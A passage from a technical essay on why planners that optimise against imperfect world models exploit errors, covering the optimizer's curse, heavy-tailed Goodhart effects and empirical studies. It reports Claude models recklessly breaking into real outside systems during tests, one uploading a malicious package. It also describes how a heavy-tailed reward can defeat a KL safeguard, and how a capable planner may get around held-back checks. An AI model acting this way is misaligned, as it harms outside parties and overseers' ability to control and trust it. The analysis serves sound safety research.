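Lobel and Parr explain why the standard formula overshoots. It adds another share $e$ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which shrinks by at most a fraction $e$ at each step and so is at least $(1-e)^{n}$ after $n$ steps. This overlap also gives the safety bound, because if every predicted outcome is safe, the probability that the real outcome is safe is at least as large as the overlap. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) likewise states the lemma in terms of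 the distance between distributions of whole outcomes, then breaks that distance into errors at each step.

The improved limit for one plan is $H-\big(1-(1-e)^{H}\big)/e$. At $e=0.001$, that is 0.274 for a day, almost the same as before, and about 7,760 out of 8,760 for a year. No better limit is possible under these assumptions. For example, suppose a network earns 1 in every hour it works, and the model omits a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour of a breakdown that nobody can repair. The model predicts 8,760 good hours in the year, but the true average is about 1,000, so the error equals the limit.

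These figures are worst-case guarantees, so a network whose model errs in harmless ways may still run safely for decades. But guaranteeing a 99% chance of a year without a violation would need an $e$ of about one in a million. Replanning each day from the real tank levels helps the objective, because it keeps each day's loss below 0.552 compared with the best plan for that day, or about 200 over the year. It helps less with the constraints, because the guaranteed chance of a year without a violation is still the daily figure raised to the power of 365, the same 0.016%.

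Ranking every pair of plans correctly is too strict a standard for calling a model "accurate enough". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, over any sufficiently rich set of plans, a model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly must put some pair in the wrong order. The proof excludes models that score every plan the same. The reversal may be tiny, however. For planners that give later steps less weight, the paper also calculates how far ahead they can look before large reversals become possible. If people tolerate reversals of up to one step's full reward, the limit is about 33 steps at $e=0.001$ and 11 at $e=0.01$. Looking ten times as far ahead requires a model roughly a hundred times as accurate.

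### Typical error and worst error

All these results need $e$ to hold in every state and for every action, including those that have never occurred. Tests usually measure the average error on recorded data, which can be very different from $e$. A model that is exactly right in 999 hours out of 1,000 and completely wrong in the remaining hour has an average error of 0.001. For a plan that keeps the network in the conditions of that one bad hour, $e$ is 1. Planners also tend to choose plans that the model overrates.

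The guarantee in *Skill-JEPA* has this limit. The paper uses the error that training minimises to bound the model's error on the first plans the planner samples, and only for a single prediction step. The bound no longer applies directly as the search moves on to better-scoring plans.

An average error also doesn't show which variables the errors are in. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) gave a planner a small grid task in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the model's twelve variables affected the task, and the rest were distractions, such as the position of a randomly moving object. The planner reached the goal in 97% of attempts with one model and 37% with another, though the models' total errors differed by only 1%. The first model's errors were in the distractions, while most of the second's were in the variables that affected the task.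 Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant variables. The researchers deliberately made half the variables irrelevant, so the experiment shows that an average can conceal a large difference in success, but not how often it does.

Large errors can also be harmless. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) reports models that planned equally well even though their average squared errors differed by a factor of two. If a model overestimates every candidate plan's score by the same amount, it still ranks the plans correctly.

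Reviewers would therefore like to know which errors matter for the task. Wang and colleagues could calculate this exactly because they had solved their grid completely. When they tried to estimate it from a learned model, as an engineer with a real system would have to, the result was negative. The answer also changed with the task. When they made a previously irrelevant colour determine which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed.

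## Why do errors that passed review appear once a planner optimises?

A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Choosing the plan with the highest score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the plan a planner returns tends to be overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

### Why the winning score is too high

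Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $V_i$ its score. Assume that the review went well and the scores are unbiased, so that each plan's error averages zero. Let $w$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan that is really best. The winner always scores at least as high as $b$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_w]$$

On average, then, the highest-scoring plan's score is at least its true value. The two averages are equal only if the plan with the highest true value always scores highest.

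That proof works for any unbiased errors, but the size of the gap depends on what the errors are like. Suppose all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average overrating of 0.85$s$ for the best of 3 plans and about 2$s$ for the best of 30. For larger numbers there is an approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*:

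$$\text{overrating} \approx s\,\big(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942\big)^{4}$$

This comes to 2.5$s$ for 100 plans and 4.9$s$ for a million.

Suppose a planner compares a million pump schedules that would all cost the same to run, and the typical error in their predicted daily cost is $100. The schedule with the lowest predicted cost will cost about $490 a day more than predicted. A reviewer who tested 500 schedules picked at random would find an average error within a few dollars of zero. That result would be correct for schedules in general, but not for the one the utility will run, which was chosen because its predicted cost was the lowest.

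Errors in real schedules aren't independent. Two schedules that differ only in whether pump 17 runs at four in the morning share nearly all their errors, which makes the overrating smaller. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper limit of $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which holds even when errors overlap. For all $2^{960}$ schedules in the example network, this limit is about 36$s$. The true figure must be far smaller, though nobody could determine it just by looking at the inputs.

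The curse also weakens when some plans really are better than others. In a 2007 *Correction*, Smith and Winkler give simulated results for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, but the chosen option is still overrated by 0.54 standard deviations. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation model.

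Selection also affects constraints, where the result can be dangerous rather than just disappointing. Suppose a million cheap schedules would actually give a hospital 18 pounds per square inch, below the required minimum of 20, and the safe schedules all cost more. If the errors in predicted pressure are independent with a standard deviation of 1, about 23,000 of the unsafe schedules will appear to meet the minimum, and the planner will return one of them. The utility could require a predicted 23 instead, a margin that looks generous for a single schedule, but with a million candidates there is still about a one-in-four chance that an unsafe one passes.

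### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with what people knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a plan's score has a normal error with standard deviation $s$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\,(V-m)$$

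The formula pulls noisier scores more strongly towards the average. If $m$, $\sigma$ and $s$ are accurate, the winner's corrected score is right on average, because the correction already accounts for everything the planner used to choose.

When every plan has the same $s$, the correction lowers expectations but does not change the ranking. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction can change the choice when $s$ varies. Suppose pump schedules typically save $100 a day, with a standard deviation of $30. One schedule is predicted to save $150, with an error of $10, and another is predicted to save $180, with an error of $60. The corrected figures are $145 and $116, so the planner should take the first.

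This is an improvement, but it gives reviewers more to check. They have to approve a distribution of true values and an error size for each plan, and the error size is hardest to know where nobody has taken measurements. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected numbers still rest on prior estimates, so at worst the method masks old mistakes. A statistician would answer that a hierarchical model can use the scores themselves to help estimate the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, mentions a second paper that took the same approach a year after Smith and Winkler. But the spread of the scores doesn't show how much of that spread is error.

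### Rare and very large errors

The formula above also assumes that extreme errors are very rare. If a million plans have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the best score will be about 6.9. The correction halves this, so the chosen plan's true value is about 3.4 above average and the search was worthwhile.

Now suppose that the model has a fault affecting one plan in a thousand, and that its error on those plans has a standard deviation of 100. The top score among a million plans will be about 324, and it will almost certainly belong to a faulty plan. The normal formula reduces that score to 162, but the plan's true expected value is about 0.03, hardly better than that of a plan picked at random. A reviewer who checked 100 random plans would miss the fault nine times out of ten.

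A correction that allowed for such faults would do much better. It would give almost no weight to the score of 324 and choose a plan scoring about 6, with a true value of roughly 2.7. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that some Bayesian models behave this way, in effect rejecting one source of information when it conflicts too strongly with the rest. They add that the theory doesn't yet cover models as complex as those people routinely use. The correction also requires knowing how often faults occur and how large they are, which is difficult to learn from a record that contains hardly any.

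Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. (The example isn't heavy-tailed in that strict sense, but it behaves the same way over the range that matters here.) Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. Let the score be $U = V + X$, where the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent. If $X$ is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then

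$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Demanding an ever higher score eventually does no better than choosing at random. But if the tail of $X$ is lighter than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

A plan's score is its true value plus any error, and a very high score usually comes from the most likely combination of the two. With normally distributed errors, an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 5 together with a true value of 5, so high scores contain some of each. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is most likely to come from a single huge error.

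The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". These results suggest the law has exceptions, because a measure still works as a target when its errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are learned objectives used to train language models, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed.

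They also show that a common safeguard can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. The safeguard penalises a language model for straying from its earlier behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. But the model can assign a tiny probability $c/t$ to an output with an enormous score $t$. This raises its average score by about $c$, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would be very small.

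Independence is the weakest assumption in these theorems. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that it fails in practice, because ambitious plans tend to be harder to evaluate. Picking the top-scoring plan is never worse on average than picking at random if the errors are independent, but it can be if they aren't, even when the scores are unbiased. Suppose half of a million plans are dull and worth 0, and the model scores them perfectly. The other half are risky and worth −1, and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring risky plan will score about 3.7, so the planner will choose it and get −1, while a random choice would average −0.5.

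A commenter on the same post doubted that the errors people worry about behave like noise at all. A measure that works in ordinary conditions may have no connection with the goal in unusual ones, as in the next example.

### A pump that nobody had tested at low flow

The water utility's world model needs an efficiency curve for each pump, giving the share of its electrical power that goes into lifting water. A pump that moves $Q$ cubic metres per second through a head of $h$ metres at efficiency $\eta$ draws

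$$P = \frac{\rho g Q h}{\eta}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity.

Suppose pump 17 adds about 50 metres of head whatever the flow. Last year it always ran between 180 and 220 litres per second, and engineers measured an efficiency of 82% at the lower end and 78% at the upper. They drew a straight line that fits the measurements well, and the model reproduces last year's electricity use to within 1%. An input reviewer who compared the model with the records would have approved it.

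At 50 litres per second, the line gives an efficiency of 95%. The actual efficiency is 35%, because a real pump's efficiency rises to a peak and then falls as the flow drops.

Pump 17 has to move 1,440 cubic metres each night. It could do this in two hours at 200 litres per second, using 245 kilowatt-hours. The planner can also hold the flow down to 50 litres per second by running neighbouring pumps into the same main, and the model predicts that eight hours at that rate will use only 206 kilowatt-hours. So the planner runs pump 17 at low flow all night. The meter records 561 kilowatt-hours, which is 2.7 times the prediction and more than twice what the old routine used.

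This error is systematic, so it won't average out. The planner will repeat it every night until somebody corrects the curve. But the planner's choices also affect which errors are discovered. If the utility extrapolated all 40 curves, some probably underestimate efficiency, for example by predicting 20% at low flow when the true figure is 60%. The planner avoids running those pumps at low flow, so no meter reading ever contradicts the model. The utility therefore discovers only the overestimates, after wasting energy by running pumps inefficiently.

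### Low average error does not guarantee a good plan

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on this problem. Engineers collect data, fit the model that predicts those data best, and compute a plan $\hat\pi$ from it. The objective is known and each step's cost lies within a fixed range. The theorem doesn't require that any model the engineers consider be exactly right. For any rival plan $\pi'$, the true expected cost $J$ satisfies

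$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi') + \text{planner's shortfall} + \frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,K\,\varepsilon$$

The shortfall is how much better $\pi'$ looks than $\hat\pi$ in the model, $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error on the kind of data the engineers collected, and $K$ grows with the range of costs and how far ahead the planner looks. For any plan, $c$ is the largest ratio of how often the plan takes an action in a given situation to how often the data contain that combination.

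The proof splits the loss into the same three parts as Lobel and Parr's. The model's error about a plan depends on its mistakes in the situations that plan reaches, but the data give only its average mistake in the recorded situations. Multiplying that average by $c$ gives an upper bound on the average mistake under the plan, since no situation has more than $c$ times as much weight under the plan as in the data.

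Suppose low flow made up one hour in a thousand of last year's records, and the new plan spends a third of its time at low flow. Then $c(\hat\pi)$ is at least 333, and an average error of 0.001 can do as much harm as an error of 0.333. If the records contain no low flow at all, $c(\hat\pi)$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Ross and Bagnell prove that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss is that large in some systems. They also regard the bad case as likely in practice, because the model may badly underestimate costs where data are sparse, and the planner favours plans with low predicted costs. People reviewing the planner's inputs can't calculate $c(\hat\pi)$ when they approve the model, because it depends on the plan.

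The proposed remedy is to keep collecting data where the planner goes. At each round, half the new data come from running the current plan and half from a fixed exploration routine, such as an expert operator's usual practice. Engineers refit the model to all the data so far and plan again. After enough rounds, $c(\hat\pi)$ disappears from the bound, leaving only $c(\pi')$, which is small if the exploration routine covers the places where good plans go. Either the best plan found along the way is good, or no available model fits the combined data and the engineers know they need a better kind of model.

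This restores the guarantee, but people can no longer approve the model before planning with it, because the evidence that the model is good enough comes from carrying out plans based on earlier, worse versions. For pump 17 that would mean one expensive night, but if a plan contaminated the water, people would find out only after it had happened.

Learned objectives have the same weakness. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers fit a reward model to outputs from an early version of a language model, then use it to judge later versions whose outputs are increasingly different. It proposes retraining the reward model periodically, giving more weight to examples that the current version is likely to produce. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces ordinary prediction error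 with a test that weights errors by how strongly optimisation favours the outputs they affect. Reweighting can only make better use of the examples developers have, so it can't supply a measurement at a flow that nobody tried.

### When people respond to the plan

A plan can also change the behaviour the world model describes. Suppose the planner saves electricity by lowering the evening water pressure in one suburb. The pressure stays above the required minimum, and the demand forecast has been accurate for years. After a month of weak showers, some residents install roof tanks with small pumps that refill overnight. Demand now peaks during the hours when the planner had scheduled the utility's own tanks to fill.

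The forecast was right about how those residents behaved under the old pressure, and a reviewer could have checked it against ten years of records without finding a flaw. But people's habits depend partly on the policy they live under, so a pattern in past data may stop holding when a government tries to exploit it. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism in 1976 of the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law similarly came from Charles Goodhart's observations about British monetary policy in the 1970s, although AI researchers now also apply the name to selection effects and to plans that leave the tested range.

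Lucas proposed modelling what people want and what limits them, which should stay the same when the policy changes, and deriving their behaviour from that. In the water example, the model would need to include what residents will pay for a good shower, which is much harder to check than a demand curve. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead state a range of human behaviour, but this helps only if whoever set the range thought of roof tanks.

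### Which errors could a better test have found?

A half-hour test at low flow with a power meter would have revealed the pump error. So would checking the straight line at zero flow, where it gives an efficiency of 100% even though the pump does no useful work. The reviewers' tests missed the error because they covered last year's operating conditions instead of those the planner would choose.

Reviewers can better choose where to check the model by running the planner on a draft of it, seeing which regions the plans reach, and taking measurements there before approving anything. This is a cheaper version of Ross and Bagnell's loop that uses bench tests instead of live operation. After each correction, the planner may move to the region the model now overrates most, so one round is rarely enough, and reviewers can't know in advance how many they will need.

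Checking each input may not reveal the selection effect, because every input can be accurate enough to pass. Testing more random plans won't reveal it either, since the scores are unbiased across random plans. Reviewers need a second estimate of the winning plan's score that the planner didn't use to choose the plan and whose errors are unrelated to those in the first. The utility could run the winning schedule through a hydraulic model that another team built from separate measurements. If both teams had copied the same efficiency curve, the second model would repeat any error in it.

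*Detect Goodhart and shut down* applies a similar idea to objectives. People describe what they want in several overlapping ways, give the planner some of the descriptions, and hold back the rest to check the finished plan. A plan that passes checks it was never optimised to pass is probably not exploiting a loophole. The post describes two ways this can fail. People may keep adjusting the objective until a plan passes, which makes the held-back checks uninformative, and a planner capable enough to know about the checks may try to get around them.

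No test on existing data could have predicted what the residents with roof tanks would do, because they only began doing it in response to the plan. The same is true of any plan that puts equipment or people into an unprecedented situation. A trial in a few streets might give some warning, but residents who expect it to end in a month have little reason to buy a tank, so even a careful trial could miss the response to a permanent change.

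## What happens when real planners optimise against imperfect models?

Selection effects should make a plan's predicted score keep improving as the planner searches longer, while the real result stalls or gets worse. Several teams have looked for this pattern by carrying out plans in games and simulators, and they found it in some systems but not others.

### A controller trained inside a learned video game

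The best-known early case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task is a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the player survives by dodging them. A run lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average.

They recorded 10,000 runs of random play and trained a world model on the recordings. The model reduced each frame to 64 numbers, then predicted the next frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted a small controller to keep the player alive as long as possible inside this model. They tested the controller, which serves as the plan here, in the real game only after training.

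In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber thought made such tricks easier to find.

Adding randomness to the model's predictions, using a setting called temperature, made the tricks less reliable. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread across runs.

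| Temperature | Inside the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survives 210 steps.

At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Anyone who watched the model for a minute would notice this error. It is harder to catch the fireballs vanishing, because that happens only when a trained controller moves in a particular way. Scores inside the model don't help in choosing the temperature either, because they are highest at 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find out that 1.15 was best.

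### Better scores and worse results

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tracked the search itself, whereas the previous experiment compared finished controllers. In their image-based planners, the world model predicts what a scene will look like after a series of actions, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues did not change the planner, but they carried out its current plan after every round.

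In one simulated task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door into another room. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted result kept getting closer to the goal. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. In every case where the researchers could compare the successful plan with the failing one that replaced it, the model scored the failing one better.

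Looking at the predictions would not have exposed these plans, because the model predicted a realistic scene in which the agent had reached the goal. Tian and colleagues tried several automatic measures of whether a predicted future looked unusual, and on Wall none did much better than guessing at telling failing plans from working ones.

They traced the failures on Wall to the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and its error on held-out data looked normal. But it predicted only half the true change in the agent's position, and the planner exploited this error by choosing oversized actions. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. The routine accuracy test missed the fault, but a reviewer could have found it by comparing the stored positions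 with the images.

Forbidding actions outside the range in the training data raised success on Wall only to 52%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, 97% of the planned actions were already within that range, and the limit did not change how many problems the planner lost. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, and a limit on single actions cannot rule those out.

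The effect is common but not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier point, and six lost 8% or less.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference. They took tasks with a known solution and, whenever the planner failed, checked how the planner's model scored that solution. If the solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, the planner had not searched well enough; otherwise, the model had overrated a bad plan.

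On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, poor search accounted for 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 of the first model's failures came from bad scoring. When the researchers made the search four times larger, successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model and from 68 to 70 with the second. On Metaworld, the larger search found a plan with a better predicted score in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with one model and rose from 27 to 34 with the other, which could be chance.

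The objective on Metaworld was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes, it scored a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions of the same outcomes, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A reviewer could therefore have tested the objective on real outcomes and correctly approved it, and the planner would still have chosen badly.

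Another experiment changed only the model, by storing the numbers in the PushT predictor less precisely. With the first model, the share of failures due to bad scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 91% at four. This is the best evidence that model error, rather than a peculiarity of the task, determines whether further search is wasted.

Two smaller studies had similar results, but they are weak evidence. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports 9, 8 and 7 successes out of 16 when a planner refined one decision 4, 8 and 12 times, but every change came from a single scene. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) reports that choosing among a kitchen robot's candidate actions by predicted value did 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random. One task caused much of that gap, and in 82% of the situations all the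 candidates led to the same outcome, so the choice could make little difference.

### When more search helps

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found large gains from a larger search. They compared 5 rounds of 64 action sequences with 30 rounds of 300. With one of their two models, the success rate of a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall. This need not contradict the decline that Tian and colleagues saw on Wall. The two studies used different trained models, and a comparison of only two search sizes can't reveal a peak between them.

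The model's final choice contributed less than these figures suggest. On PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a marked spot, the small search ended with a working plan among its candidates in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scoring candidate worked in only 56.2%. After the large search, the top-scoring candidate worked in 75.7% of episodes, no better than the 76.9% for one picked at random from the final round. The scores had steered the search towards a region of mostly good plans but didn't help to pick out the best one. A planner can therefore be useful even if its model ranks the final candidates poorly.

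Replanning also helped. When the agent carried out only the first part of each plan, looked at the result and planned again, success on PointMaze rose from 77.1% to 91.0%. New observations corrected the model's mistakes before they built up. This works for a ball in a maze because a wrong move wastes only a little time.

Whether search helps also depends on what the training data covered. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate a video of what each action would do in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*. They varied how often the training clips showed anything other than a default action, and measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In a simulated block-pushing task, considering 128 candidates instead of 16 cut regret with the standard model from 0.45 to 0.30 when 5% of clips showed other actions.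 When only 0.5% did, regret stayed at about 0.75 however many candidates the planner considered. Ross and Bagnell's theorem predicts this kind of result, because its guarantee weakens as the plan moves into situations that are rare in the data.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether good-looking videos indicate good decisions. The 22% of decisions whose videos scored highest on a standard measure of image accuracy had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest, so a reviewer who trusted those videos would have approved worse decisions on average.

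People's preferences are a doubtful test for a similar reason. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching over several predicted futures raised the system's rating by 27% compared with writing out a single plan. But the rating reflects which written plans people preferred, not whether anyone could carry them out successfully.

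More powerful optimisation doesn't always exploit more model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample. All of them overrated their plans by nearly the same amount, 2.05 to 2.19 points when looking 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 points when looking 30 steps ahead. The paper attributes this optimism to how the system estimates long-term value, and finds no evidence that adding gradients to a sampling planner increases it.

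A practical response is to search less. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that much smaller searches can perform competitively, and that how much search is enough differs for each pairing of model and task. They find this amount by comparing the planner's results on the task at different search sizes, so nobody could determine it from the planner's inputs alone.

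### Leaving the model out

If a model is bad enough, ignoring it can work better than optimising against it. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues looked up the 30 recorded demonstrations whose start and end positions best matched the task. Using the world model to choose among them solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging the 30 action sequences and carrying out the result solved 127. Averaging relied on knowing where the robot's hand should finish, and solved only 13 tasks without that information. It also did much worse than planning on PushT, where the model was accurate and the path had to be precise.

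Investors have a much longer record of the same problem. A standard portfolio optimiser takes estimates of each asset's average return, volatility and correlation with other assets, and returns the mix with the best predicted balance of return and risk. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989), Richard Michaud called such programs "estimation-error maximizers". They put the most money into assets with high estimated returns, low estimated risk and low or negative estimated correlations with other assets, and the estimates for these assets are the most likely to be too optimistic.

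Suppose two shares each earn an average of 8% a year more than a safe investment, with a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.95. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of both. After ten years of data, the estimated gap between their returns has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so an investor could easily measure 9% for one and 7% for the other. If the estimates of risk are exactly right, the optimiser will put $294 into the first share for every $100 invested, and fund this by short-selling $194 of the second. It predicts that this portfolio will earn 12.9% a year more than the safe investment. The true average is 8%, the same as for equal holdings, but the volatility is 25% instead of just under 20%.

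A 2-point error in a single estimate turned a sensible portfolio into an extreme one. The two shares are so similar that the model assigns almost no risk to betting on the difference between them, so under the model even a small mistaken advantage justifies a very large bet.

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 portfolio optimisation methods, many of them designed to reduce estimation error, with a rule that puts the same amount into every asset. Across seven sets of market data, none of the 14 consistently beat equal weighting on return for risk or on the amount of trading required. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they calculated that the basic method and its extensions would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

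The finding doesn't show that optimisation fails in general, because expected returns are unusually hard to estimate and equal weighting is already a good portfolio. In a water network, by contrast, running every pump for the same number of hours would be a poor plan. But if readable inputs were enough, portfolio choice should have been an easy case, since an investor's inputs are short and readable and experts have worked on them for decades.

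### A wrong description of the surroundings

People can also give an AI a false description of where it is operating. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

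These agents had no written objective to maximise over a separate world model, so they are not explicit planners. Anthropic partly blamed their behaviour, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Even so, the incidents show that a careful reading can miss a false input. The statement about the simulation was clear, and the testers believed it. To find the error, somebody had to test the network connection. A strict planner would have been worse placed than these agents in one respect, because it cannot detect errors in its world model unless another component compares the model with what is happening.

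### Success with imperfect models

Some systems do very well with learned models. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recorded data. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Like the best of the Doom controllers, Dreamer 4 improved its behaviour only inside a learned model and then succeeded in the real game.

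The model was far more accurate than earlier ones, and the training method left the system less room to exploit the model's errors. Each imagined run began from a recorded situation. The system first learned to imitate the recordings, and a penalty then kept it from straying too far from that behaviour. Training took account of whether a predicted result was better or worse than expected, but not by how much. Hafner and colleagues ignored the size of the difference to balance easy and hard tasks. Ignoring it should also limit the harm from rare, hugely overrated outcomes, which Kwa and colleagues showed can defeat this kind of penalty.

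*Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that stays close to familiar behaviour by drawing its candidates from around the actions its existing policy would take. The paper acknowledges that this reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it.

Agents had a different kind of success on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested agents that write down their understanding of each game, in some versions as a program. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that language models would write world models as programs because people can read them.

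Rodionov compared four versions of the same agent on 25 public games. The first kept notes in plain text. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify its program. The fourth also had to replay its recorded actions in the program and match every recorded screen exactly. Scores combine the levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with a human baseline.

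| Language model and effort | Text notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring agents to write a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The replay version always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as text notes. It also had templates and diagnostic tools that the other versions lacked, so replay may not explain its whole lead. Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The choice of language model and effort usually affected the score more than the form of the world model did.

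In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay version completed all 183 levels in 8,347 actions, less than half the human baseline of 17,135. At the highest effort setting, the version with text notes also completed every level, in 10,111 actions. The games were public before that model came out, so its training data may have included them.

These agents succeeded without anyone approving their world models in advance. They acted, saw where their predictions failed and revised their models. A wrong prediction in a puzzle game usually wastes only a few moves, though in one run that Rodionov discarded after a technical failure, the replay agent took 1,008 actions on a first level with a human baseline of 61. The replay test can't prevent wrong predictions, because a program may reproduce every screen recorded so far and still be wrong about the next move.

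## How much does checking part of a world model prove about the whole?

The rules of a puzzle game fit into a short program. A model of a hospital system or a national power grid would be much larger, and people might have time to check only part of it.

Knowledge bases and medical vocabularies are the closest existing things to the broad, readable world models that davidad has in mind. They store facts and definitions in a form that computers can reason with, but seldom record what an action leads to. But they show how big an explicit description of the world gets, and people have audited them for decades.

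SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records used in more than 80 countries, had over 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships in December 2025, according to Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026) in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*. Cyc, a four-decade attempt to write down common sense in formal logic, holds tens of millions of hand-written assertions, as Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Wikidata is a public collection of 8.08 billion facts about 240 million things, according to OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025).

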